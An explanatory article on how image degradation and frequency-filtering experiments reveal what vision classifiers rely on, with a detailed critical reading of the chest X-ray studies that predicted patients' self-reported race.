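# Image corruption, cropping and frequency filtering as tests of how vision models infer demographic attributes

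## How degrading an image tests what a classifier relies on

In image degradation tests, researchers damage pictures in a controlled way, by blurring them, cropping them, covering parts of them or filtering out fine detail, and then measure how well a computer program can still classify them. If the score drops sharply when a certain property of the picture is removed, the program probably relied on that property. Psychologists and computer scientists developed these tests to study how people recognise faces and how programs recognise objects.

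Researchers have since applied these tests to programs that predict a demographic attribute, meaning a label such as sex, age group or race, from images in which experts find no sign of it. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained programs that identified patients' race from chest X-rays almost without error, although radiologists cannot do this. Race here means self-reported race, which the study treats as a social, political and legal construct and not as genetic ancestry.

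Those X-rays must contain a cue, meaning any property of an image from which a program can predict the attribute. The cue might be a feature of the body, but it could equally be a scanner setting or a habit of the technician. Degradation tests help narrow down the possibilities.

### What the score measures

An image classifier reads a picture as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture), and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes their usual design. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the previous layer, sets negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The final layer turns the result into probabilities.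 Training compares these probabilities with the true labels and adjusts the filters in small steps to reduce the error. The researcher supplies only images and labels, so the classifier can come to rely on any property that goes along with the label in the training images.

Studies of demographic attributes mostly report performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal CT scans on a five-step scale of suspicion. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 of the 58 × 51 = 2,958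 possible pairs, counting ties as halves, so the AUC was 0.893. The main chest X-ray networks of Banerjee and colleagues reached 0.97 to 0.99 in identifying Black patients.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change with how common the group is or with the threshold between "yes" and "no".

A high AUC or accuracy shows that the classifier has picked up some cue in the test images, but not which cue. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of one added pixel encoded the right answer. A network trained on those images can score very well without using the pen strokes at all, and it fails once the pixel is removed. Real image collections can contain similar cues. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin,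 Hou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known set of photographs in which the pictures of horses carried a source tag, and networks learned to use the tag. Such cues are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the available data but are not what the task is meant to measure. When the test and training images come from the same collection, a network that relies on the tag can score the same as one that recognises the horse.

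### Noise, blur, shrinking, cropping and masking

Two short rows of pixel values can serve as test images. The "stripe" is 10, 14, 10, 14. The "edge" is 10, 10, 10, 10, 14, 14, 14, 14, a dark area next to a brighter one.

*Gaussian noise* adds to every pixel a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The stripe might become 11.3, 12.8, 9.1, 14.6. The variance of the curve sets the strength of the noise. Banerjee and colleagues used a variance of 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32, or nearly a third of the range on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise masks the content of an image rather than deleting it, and it usually masks fine detail first. As Yin and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise is equally strong at every level of detail, whereas the contents of natural images are concentrated in slow changes of brightness. The noise therefore hides the weak fine detail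 while the broad light and dark areas remain visible.

*Blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter, the inner pixels of the stripe all become 12, so the stripe disappears. The edge remains but is more gradual, with values of 10, 11, 13 and 14 around the jump. A Gaussian blur takes its weights from a bell curve, and a wider curve blurs the image more.

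*Down-sampling* makes the image smaller. Averaging the pixels in pairs turns the stripe into 12, 12 and the edge into 10, 10, 14, 14. A cruder method keeps every second pixel and discards the rest. This turns the stripe into 10, 10, which loses the pattern and also darkens the row. A study that reports only "low resolution" therefore leaves out an important detail, the method used. Banerjee and colleagues shrank chest images from 512 × 512 pixels down to 4 × 4, or sixteen pixels in total.

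*Cropping* keeps one rectangle of the image and discards the rest. Many networks accept only one input size, so experimenters often enlarge the crop to fit, which changes the scale of everything in it. *Masking* keeps the original frame and overwrites a region with black, grey or random pixels. Both operations test where a cue is, while blur and down-sampling test how fine it is. None of these operations isolates a cue perfectly, because a mask adds borders and a crop's framing can reveal which part of the body it came from.

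### Filtering by frequency

Frequency filters separate coarse structure from fine detail more exactly than blur does. They use the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a regular rise and fall of brightness that forms soft, parallel stripes with a particular spacing, direction and strength. Stripes that are closer together have a higher frequency.

The transform measures how much of each wave the stripe's row of pixels contains by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and averaging the products. The constant "wave" gives (10 + 14 + 10 + 14) / 4 = 12. The fastest possible wave alternates between +1 and −1 and gives (10 − 14 + 10 − 14) / 4 = −2. The wave in between, with one cycle over the four pixels, gives zero. The row is therefore a constant 12 plus an alternation of −2, +2, −2, +2. A low-pass filter keeps the slow part and returns 12, 12, 12, 12, while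 a high-pass filter returns the alternation.

A picture needs the same three steps. First the computer applies the two-dimensional transform, which yields one number (a coefficient) for each wave. It lays these out on a grid with the constant in the centre and faster waves further out. Next it sets some of the coefficients to zero. A low-pass filter zeroes everything outside a circle around the centre, a high-pass filter everything inside it. A band-pass filter keeps only a ring between two circles, and a notch filter removes only the ring. Finally the computer transforms back and has a picture again. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) writes the whole operation in one line:

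X_filtered = F⁻¹( F(X) ⊙ M_r )

Here X is the image, F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse. M_r is a grid of ones and zeros separated by a circle of radius r, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Yin and colleagues use a square instead of a circle, while Şirin and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and remove diagonals. A "radius of 10" in one paper is therefore not the same filter as a "bandwidth of 10" in another, and even the same radius has a different effect on a larger image.

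It is tempting to equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture. Banerjee and colleagues do so in passing, with "textural" for the high and "structural" for the low. The eight-pixel edge shows why this is too simple. It contains no texture at all, only a boundary, and yet it does not fit into the low frequencies:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
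| Original edge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Constant plus slowest wave | 11.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| All faster waves | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The two lower rows add up to the original. About 85% of the variation (measured as squared deviation from the average) comes from the slowest wave and 15% from faster ones. The faster part is largest right beside the jump, at pixels 4 and 5. It is also large at pixels 1 and 8, because the transform treats the row as if it repeated end to end, which creates a second jump where the ends meet. A high-pass filtered picture therefore keeps outlines, and with them shape. The values in the middle row fall below the original's minimum, to 9.6, and rise above its maximum, to 14.4, so a filter with a sharp cut-off adds ripples as well as removing detail.

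Networks that classify textures can also rely on low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues studied tasks where the useful information is a fine repeated pattern, such as classifying fabrics or microscope images of tissue, and found that networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies. They attribute these frequencies to background features like shading and camera effects. To test reliance on shape or texture, it may be better to suppress those features directly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and compared the losses in performance. They found that networks trained on everyday photographs depend mainly on local shape, contrary to a widespread view that convolutional networks depend mainly on texture. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks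 for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so results from everyday photographs are a poor guide to what networks use in medical images.

### Necessary, sufficient, redundant

A cue is *necessary* for a classifier if the score falls to chance without it. It is *sufficient* if the score holds up when the image contains that cue and nothing else of use. Cues are *redundant* if each is sufficient, so that losing any one changes the score little. In practice, scores usually fall only part of the way to chance, so necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. Both also depend on the classifier and the set of images.

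Redundancy is what makes these experiments hard to read. Suppose that every member of a group has a bright spot in the left half of the image and another in the right half, and that non-members have neither. Each spot by itself gives the label away. One classifier responds to either spot. Another, trained on the same images, happens to have picked up only the left one. On intact images their results are identical. Now mask one half, then the other, then both:

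| AUC | Intact | Left half masked | Right half masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that responds to either spot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Classifier that responds to the left spot only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New classifier, trained afresh on the masked images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the classifier in the top row, masking either half alone does not lower the AUC. With both halves masked, all images look alike, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Either half is therefore sufficient without the other. Removing one cue at a time cannot show this, and may wrongly suggest that neither half matters or that the information is elsewhere. Experimenters must remove cues together or show them one at a time, and the number of combinations grows fast. An image cut into nine squares has 512 patterns of covered and uncovered squares.

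The choice of metric can matter too. Suppose a classifier counts the spots and answers "member" only when it finds two. Masking the left half leaves members with one visible spot and non-members with none. The AUC is still 1 because every member still scores higher than every non-member. But the classifier now answers "non-member" for everybody, so its accuracy falls to 50% if half of the people are members.

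### Testing the old network or training a new one

The bottom row of the table differs from the others in design. In *test-time degradation*, the experimenter gives damaged images to a network already trained on intact ones. In *retraining on degraded images*, the experimenter trains a new network on images damaged in the same way as the test images.

Degrading images at test time shows what one particular network relies on. If its score holds up, the network does not need what the operation removed, and what remains is enough for it. If the score falls, the network may have depended on the missing property, but the score can also fall because degraded images look unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining on degraded images tests what information they still contain. If the new network does well, the images still contain a sufficient cue, though not necessarily the one the original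 network relied on. In the toy case, the retrained classifier gives the same three results whichever spot the original had learned. A lower score after retraining suggests that little usable information is left, at least for that kind of network and that amount of training data.

A classifier can fail to use information that remains in a degraded image. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When a severe low-pass filter was applied at test time, an ordinary network classified only 18.6% of the images correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A second network, trained with an added penalty that steered it towards low frequencies, classified 78.3% of the same filtered images correctly, so they still contained enough information to classify most of them.

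Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on filtered versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With a low-pass filter so strong that the pictures looked like blobs of colour, a network still classified over 30% of the test images correctly. With an extreme high-pass filter, which left detail that people can barely see, networks reached 50%. Guessing would give 0.1%. The researchers had to increase the contrast of the fine detail to make it visible in print, so people struggle with these images partly because the detail is faint. Coarse colour and very fine detail each carry a lot of information about what is in a photograph, but these results don't show which of them a network trained on unfiltered photographs would use.

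The most direct comparison of the two designs is in the 2026 study by Şirin and colleagues, who ran both on the same tasks. In one series, they trained a new network from scratch at every level of filtering. In the other, they kept the trained network fixed, removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images, and measured each band's contribution by the loss of accuracy. The fixed networks relied heavily on the lowest frequencies. But when the researchers removed those frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on the texture tasks, compared with 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The networks had relied on a cue that was unnecessary and worse than the alternative. Retraining alone would have suggested that the low frequencies were unimportant, whereas the test-time losses alone would have made them seem indispensable.

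Retraining very large models is rarely practical, which leaves tests on the finished model. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) suppresses one frequency band at a time in the images given to language models that accept pictures, and measures how much classification accuracy falls each time. Banerjee and colleagues used both designs in their chest X-ray work. They retrained their networks for the frequency filters and reduced resolutions but added noise and blur only to the test images, so the scores from the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable.

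### Where the tests came from

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a network that names the object in a photograph has located the object or merely used its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position, which gave a map of the regions that matter. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's answer was "Pomeranian" at most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view. For a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the final answer was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response to something in an image therefore does not establish that the decision depends on it. A later survey of visualization methods, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned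 Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), describes a 2014 variant that fills the square with random pixels instead of grey.

A sliding square still removes only one region at a time. If two redundant cues are too far apart for the square to cover both at once, the map can show no effect at either cue.

Psychologists had already done the reverse, revealing small parts of an image instead of hiding them. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, tested which parts of a face people use to judge gender, expression or identity. As Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) describe in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, the experimenters split each face photograph into six frequency bands, kept the coarsest as a background, and covered each of the others with a grey mask that had soft round holes, the "bubbles", at random places. Forty-five students, 15 per task,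 judged the resulting images. The experimenters adjusted the number of bubbles to keep accuracy at 75%, which took an average of 20 bubbles for gender, 33 for identity and 15 for expression.

For each spot on the face in each frequency band, the experimenters took the trials in which a bubble had revealed that spot and calculated the share answered correctly. A share clearly above 75% means the spot helped. For gender, the finest band helped only at the eye on the left side of the picture, while the mouth mattered at coarser scales. Bonnar and colleagues also ran the task on a simple program that matched the visible fragments against stored copies of the faces. The program's map of helpful spots agreed only partly with the human one, so people did not simply rely on the spots where the photographs of men and women differed most. In the same way, what a retrained network can find in an image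 differs from what an existing network uses.

Others have since extended the method. *Strategy Shift Toward Lower Spatial Frequencies*, a study of moving and still facial expressions, replaces the random holes with a random frequency filter on every trial. This produces a full curve showing how useful each frequency is, whereas a fixed low-pass or high-pass cut-off gives only a coarse comparison. *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* applies both the grey patch and the bubbles to an artificial network that classifies emotions.

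A correct answer in a Bubbles trial shows that the visible fragments were sufficient. Gosselin and Schyns then showed people only the regions that had proved helpful, found that they did about as well as with whole faces, and concluded that these were the regions people use. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, objected that redundancy would produce the same result. A person may use one or two features of a whole face and ignore the rest. When a bubble exposes only an ignored feature, that person uses it instead, and over hundreds of trials the map of helpful regions accumulates features that play no part in ordinary viewing.

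Murray and Gold backed this with an experiment on a figure made of four clipped discs. Earlier work with intact figures under light noise had found that people judged one version of it from a single disc. When Murray and Gold's three participants saw the figure through bubbles, they all used two or three discs for the same judgement. The experiment was small and the task artificial, but it shows that presenting only fragments can change the strategy being studied. Murray and Gold also proved that for an observer who adds up weighted pixel values, a bubbles map recovers only the product of the weight the observer gives to a spot and the difference between the two kinds of image at that spot. The map therefore misses any region that influences the answer but carries no information about the label. Gosselin and Schyns published a reply, and Murray and Gold (2004) answered that the relation holds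 for such linear observers but not in general.

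## Race from chest X-rays: frequency filtering, resolution, noise and blur

Banerjee and colleagues first released their chest X-ray study as a preprint. A year later, *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), with revised patient counts and scores. Both versions describe the same kinds of experiment on filtered, shrunken, noisy and blurred X-rays. The scores below for individual frequency bands come from the preprint's supplement.

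### Data, labels and baseline scores

The team trained its main networks on three collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, CheXpert comes from Stanford, and a private collection comes from Emory University in Atlanta. The journal article gives these counts:

| Collection | Patients | Images | Black | Asian | White | Race unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
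| MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 228,915 | 16.9% | 3.6% | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| CheXpert | 65,400 | 223,414 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 56.2% | 28.2% |
| Emory | 90,518 | 227,872 | 46.8% | 3.6% | 42.1% | 7.5% |

The labels are the patients' self-reported race. The team excluded patients labelled Hispanic or Latino, because the collections recorded this in different ways, and also excluded groups too small to analyse, such as Native American patients. Each network therefore classified patients as Asian, Black or White, and each AUC measures how well it separated one of these groups from the other two combined.

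The team took three standard convolutional networks (ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) that had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained them further on X-rays of 320 or 224 pixels a side. During this training, the team randomly flipped, rotated and zoomed the X-rays, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training images.

On new patients from the same collection, ResNet-34 reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for every group. On patients from a different hospital, it reached 0.91 to 0.98. The lowest of these scores were for Asian patients at Emory, who make up only a small part of that collection. Networks that separated Black from White patients on other kinds of image reached an AUC of 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other sources), 0.91 for X-rays of the neck and 0.81 for mammograms.

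Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the networks do not rely on local quirks in how a hospital takes its images. The external tests support this for quirks of a single hospital. But all the chest X-rays came from the United States, so the tests could not rule out that the networks rely on imaging practices common to American hospitals.

Gichoya and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Jabbour and colleagues was much less successful, with an AUC of only 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) on 1,296 chest X-rays from another institution. Jabbour's team had trained a model on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then fine-tuned only its final layers on the small collection. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this procedure lowered the score, but they could not check because they had no access to the images.

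### Body size and disease as explanations

Banerjee and colleagues tested the obvious explanations separately from the image degradation. One is body size, since fat and muscle change how a chest X-ray looks. In the CheXpert records, a regression that predicted race from body-mass index (BMI) alone had an AUC of 0.55. Whether the hospital had recorded a BMI predicted race even less well, with an AUC of 0.52. The team also trained and tested networks separately within four BMI classes of MIMIC-CXR, from underweight to obese, and the AUCs were still between 0.89 and 0.98.

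Another possibility is that the network detects diseases that are more common in one group. The team gave three kinds of classifier only the 14 disease labels that came with each X-ray to predict race from. The best AUC was 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert. On X-rays labelled "no finding", the image network still reached 0.91 to 0.95, about the same as for all patients. Age, sex, disease and body size together gave only 0.65 in the Emory data, compared with more than 0.95 from the images.

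The low scores from BMI and disease labels are only limited evidence that the image network doesn't rely on body size or disease. BMI is a single number, and 14 labels are a crude record of someone's health. An X-ray shows where the fat is and how far a disease has progressed, so a network could learn more from body size and disease than these classifiers did. The tests within BMI classes and among patients without findings are more convincing because they measure the image network's performance with the suspected cause held roughly constant.

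Gichoya and colleagues also trained a network on a version of MIMIC-CXR in which diseases were equally common across racial groups. Its AUC for Black patients was only 0.75, which does not fit so well with the other results. They list the figure in a table but do not discuss it in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have had too few to learn from. Part of what the other networks learned may also have been associated with disease.

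### Low-pass and high-pass filters

The team ran the frequency experiments on MIMIC-CXR with DenseNet-121, which scored 0.93 to 0.94 on intact images. They kept only the frequency coefficients inside a circle of diameter *d* (low-pass) or outside it (high-pass), and trained and tested a new network at each setting. The scores therefore measure how much usable information about race remains in the filtered X-rays.

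With low-pass filtering, performance fell sharply only at a filter diameter of around 10, which reduces the X-ray to little more than a few blurry patches. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high up to a diameter of about 100. The radiologists on the team could find no anatomy in the high-pass images and were not even sure they were looking at an X-ray. In MIT News' *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi called this concerning because superhuman abilities are harder to control.

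A count of the coefficients puts this in proportion. DenseNet-121 took images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 50,176 coefficients. If the team filtered at that size, the share inside the circle is

π(*d*/2)² / 224²

This comes to about 79 coefficients (0.16%) for a diameter of 10 and about 7,850 (16%) for a diameter of 100. The high-pass X-rays that no radiologist could recognise therefore still contained 84% of the coefficients. People see nothing in them because the missing 16% carries most of the contrast and what remains is faint, as in the high-pass photographs of Yin and colleagues. So whether a person can recognise a filtered X-ray is a poor measure of how much information the filter has removed.

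The preprint is inconsistent about what *d* means. Banerjee and colleagues define it in the supplement as the diameter of the circle, but in the caption under the two performance curves they write that the diameter "refers to the radius of the mask". If the numbers are radii, the circles have four times the area. A value of 10 then covers 0.63% of the coefficients and a value of 100 covers 63%, so the unrecognisable pictures would have kept 37% of their coefficients instead of 84%. In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues label the axis "Diameter (pixels)" and omit the sentence about the radius.

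### Which frequency bands are enough

A high-pass filter keeps everything above its limit, so a good score does not show which of the remaining frequencies matter. The team therefore also trained networks on single bands (band-pass filtering) and on images with only one band removed (notch filtering). Banerjee and colleagues report these results as AUCs for White patients. The table combines the results for the six neighbouring bands, treating the filter limits as diameters. The second column gives the wavelengths in each band, assuming the X-ray spans about 40 cm.

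| Band | Wave length | Share of coefficients | AUC with only this band | AUC without this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 3.2–8 cm | 0.8% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 1.6–3.2 cm | 2.9% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 1.1–1.6 cm | 4.9% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 8–11 mm | 6.8% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 6.4–8 mm | 8.8% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 5.3–6.4 mm | 10.8% | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Removing any single band in the table leaves an AUC of at least 0.90, so no one band is necessary. Each band alone gives a score well above chance but below full performance. The coarse bands carry far more information for their size. The 10–25 band holds less than 1% of the coefficients and gives an AUC of 0.86, while the 125–150 band holds 13 times as many and gives 0.75.

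The lowest frequencies, below 10, are not necessary either. They include the picture's average brightness and any gradual change from one side to the other. Networks trained only on frequencies between 10 and 150 still reached 0.91, so overall brightness cannot be the whole explanation.

The wider notches show how much the effect of removing a band depends on what else is missing:

| Band removed | AUC |
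|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.90 |
| 10–50 | 0.89 |
| 10–75 | 0.87 |
| 10–100 | 0.85 |
| 10–125 | 0.82 |
| 10–150 | 0.82 |
| 25–150 | 0.89 |

In the last two rows, the AUC falls from 0.89 when the filter removes 25–150 to 0.82 when it also removes the 10–25 band, a drop of 0.07. Removing the 10–25 band from an otherwise intact image lowers the AUC by only about 0.01, because the network can get most of the same information from other bands. The bands are redundant in the same way as the two bright spots in the earlier example, but to a lesser degree.

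If the limits are diameters, even the most severe notch filter, 10–150, keeps the 79 or so lowest-frequency coefficients and all those above 150, which make up 65% of the total. The team did not test the frequencies above 150 on their own.

No band or notch filter setting gave an AUC above 0.91, although the unfiltered DenseNet-121 scored 0.94 for White patients. The filters may not be the reason, because many quite different settings reached exactly 0.91, which suggests that this set of experiments had a slightly lower baseline. Gichoya and colleagues' list of contributions shows that different people ran the filtering tests, the resolution tests, and the noise and blur tests, so small differences between the three sets of scores mean little.

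### Resolution

The team also shrank the MIMIC-CXR images to a range of sizes and trained a new ResNet-34 for each. Banerjee and colleagues report these AUCs, among others:

| Pixels per side | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
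| 60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 160 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 320 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reducing the images from 512 to 160 pixels a side discards 90% of the pixels but lowers performance by at most 0.03. Below 160 pixels, performance declines steadily. If the models relied on a single fine structure, such as a small printed mark, performance would more likely drop sharply at the size where that structure becomes illegible.

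The scores of 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4 pixels need no unusual explanation. They are about what age, sex, disease and body size gave together in the Emory data. Sixteen brightness values can reflect how large the patient is, how much of the frame the lungs fill and how the technician positioned and exposed the image, and any of these could differ slightly between groups. The 4 × 4 result has attracted attention because nobody could tell that such an image is an X-ray, but the scores above 0.9 at 80 pixels or more are much harder to explain.

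A rough comparison of these results also suggests that the filter limits are radii rather than diameters. An image of *N* × *N* pixels can hold waves of up to *N*/2 cycles across its width, so shrinking an image to that size keeps about the same waves as a low-pass filter of diameter *N*. If the limits were diameters, the whole 10–25 band would fit into an image of 25 × 25 pixels. But that band gave 0.86 for White patients, while images of 24 × 24 pixels, which also contain the slower waves, gave only 0.76. If the limits are radii, the band needs an image of 50 × 50 pixels. The resolution table has 0.83 at 40 pixels and 0.87 at 60, which fits the band's 0.86 much better.

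This evidence for the radius is suggestive at best. The filter and resolution experiments used different networks, and ResNet-34 reduces its input 32-fold, so it may handle tiny images badly even when they contain the information. The published curves also provide evidence against the radius. Their horizontal axis runs to 200, and a circle with a radius of 200 would cover the entire grid of a 224-pixel image, so a high-pass filter would remove everything. Anyone reusing the numbers can check the definition in the team's published code.

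### Noise and blur

For noise and blur, the team degraded only the test images and kept a DenseNet-121 that it had trained on intact X-rays. The AUC fell much further than in most of the filter experiments:

| Test images | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

These figures come from a table in the preprint's supplement, and they differ from those in the preprint's text, where Banerjee and colleagues put the AUC at 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. In the journal's main text, Gichoya and colleagues repeat these higher figures and refer to the appendix for details. The text's range for blurred images is the same as the table's range for noisy ones, so someone may have mixed up two rows. That would not explain the range of 0.74 to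 0.80, which does not appear in the table.

Gichoya and colleagues write that no reasonable reduction in resolution, and no addition of noise, removed the ability to detect race, and that AI can "accurately predict" race from noised images. Whichever figure is right, a fall from 0.94 to about 0.7, or even to 0.8, is a large loss. The team can fairly claim only that the score stayed above chance.

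However, this drop in performance does not show that noise and blur destroyed the information. The network was trained on flipped, rotated and zoomed X-rays, but the team does not list noise or blur among these random changes, so the test images were probably unlike anything in its training data. In the resolution table, a network retrained on images of 8 × 8 pixels reached 0.68 to 0.72, which is higher than the fixed network's tabulated scores on blurred X-rays. Either the blur left less than 64 pixels' worth of detail, or the fixed network failed to use much of the detail that remained. The preprint does not give the width of the blur, so we cannot tell which.

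The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the noisy image over blocks of 7 × 7 pixels produces a 32 × 32 image and reduces the noise by a factor of 7, to about 0.045. Networks retrained on clean images of that size scored 0.78 to 0.79, while the fixed network scored 0.64 to 0.72 on noisy images. A network trained on noisy X-rays could learn to do this averaging and would probably do better than the fixed one, although the remaining noise might hide some of the differences.

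Blur is a kind of low-pass filtering. Both versions of the study list these results together with those for filters and resolution, which makes blur look far more destructive than low-pass filtering, but much of the apparent difference may come from the lack of retraining.

### Is the information "throughout the image frequency spectrum"?

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that features relevant to race are present "throughout the image frequency spectrum". Their tables support much of this conclusion. A network can find usable information in every band they tested, from wavelengths of several centimetres down to about half a centimetre, so filtering out one narrow band cannot remove the information.

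But the filter experiments used reduced images. Digital chest X-rays usually have two to three thousand pixels a side. At 224 pixels, one pixel covers almost 2 mm of a 40 cm image, and the shortest horizontal wave the image can represent is about 3.6 mm long, so the experiments do not test finer detail. The information is also spread unevenly across frequencies, as the much weaker 125–150 band shows. And since the team retrained the network for every filter, the results do not show which frequencies a network uses when all are available.

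Banerjee and colleagues argue that it will be very difficult to remove racial information from X-rays without making them useless for diagnosis. They say they could reduce the detection of race only by degrading the images so much that they would expect diagnostic performance to suffer too. This expectation is plausible, but testing it would require training disease classifiers on the same filtered images and comparing their drop in performance with the drop in race detection. A filter that lowers performance by 0.1 for race and 0.02 for pneumonia might be worth using.

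### One cue or many

Information "throughout the spectrum" could come from a single cue rather than a separate cue at each level of detail. The eight-pixel edge in the earlier example was one boundary between dark and bright, and it had both a slow part and a fast part. The outline of a rib has both parts too. If two groups differed only in the brightness of their ribs, a network could detect that difference from any band alone, as broad pale stripes in the coarse bands or thin outlines in the fine ones.

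The frequency bands might instead each relate to race in a different way, with the coarse bands reflecting the shape of the chest, the middle ones the bones and the finest the grain of the detector. The AUC for each band alone could be the same in both cases.

The scores for combined bands give some indication of how far the information overlaps. Suppose that a network's scores follow a bell curve within each group, with equal spread, and that the two averages lie *s* standard deviations apart. Then

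AUC = Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If two bands provide independent evidence, a network that sees both should achieve a separation of

*s* = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

An AUC of 0.84 for the 100–125 band corresponds to a separation of 1.41, and 0.75 for the 125–150 band to 0.95. Together they should give 1.70, or an AUC of 0.89. The network trained on 100–150 got 0.84, no more than it would have got without the finer band. Other neighbours show the same pattern:

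| Bands combined | AUC of each alone | Expected if independent | AUC of the network that saw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–25 and 25–50 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 and 75–100 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 75–100 and 100–125 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 100–125 and 125–150 | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

So neighbouring bands seem to share much of their information. The calculation is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and a network may not combine its evidence in the best way. In the upper rows, the apparent ceiling of 0.91 may also affect the result. Shared information does not imply a single cue, because two separate cues, such as chest shape and the visibility of the ribs, could overlap in the same way if they tended to occur in the same patients. If networks trained on distant bands misclassified the same people, a common cue would be more likely, though mistaken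 labels could also cause shared errors.

A cue's presence across many frequencies is not evidence that it is anatomical. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which large dataset an ordinary photograph came from. Accuracy was 79.2% after retraining on high frequencies only and 70.4% after retraining on low frequencies only, both fairly close to the accuracy on intact images. The label reflects how a dataset was assembled, yet the networks could predict it from either coarse or fine detail. Differences in how hospitals take or process X-rays could be spread just as widely across frequencies.

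Researchers have also tried to identify the cues directly. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method that exaggerates or reduces particular features in an X-ray so that experts can describe what changes along with a classifier's output. As the predicted probability that a patient was Black rose, the ribs, shoulder blades and other bones became more conspicuous and the upper lungs became smaller. The position of the collarbones was a third candidate. All three cues are compatible with the filter results because they involve edges, which would appear in several frequency bands. However, they may not reflect differences in anatomy. For example, the expert panel noted that Black and other patients might differ in how often they had their X-rays taken as inpatients, which could affect one of these associations.

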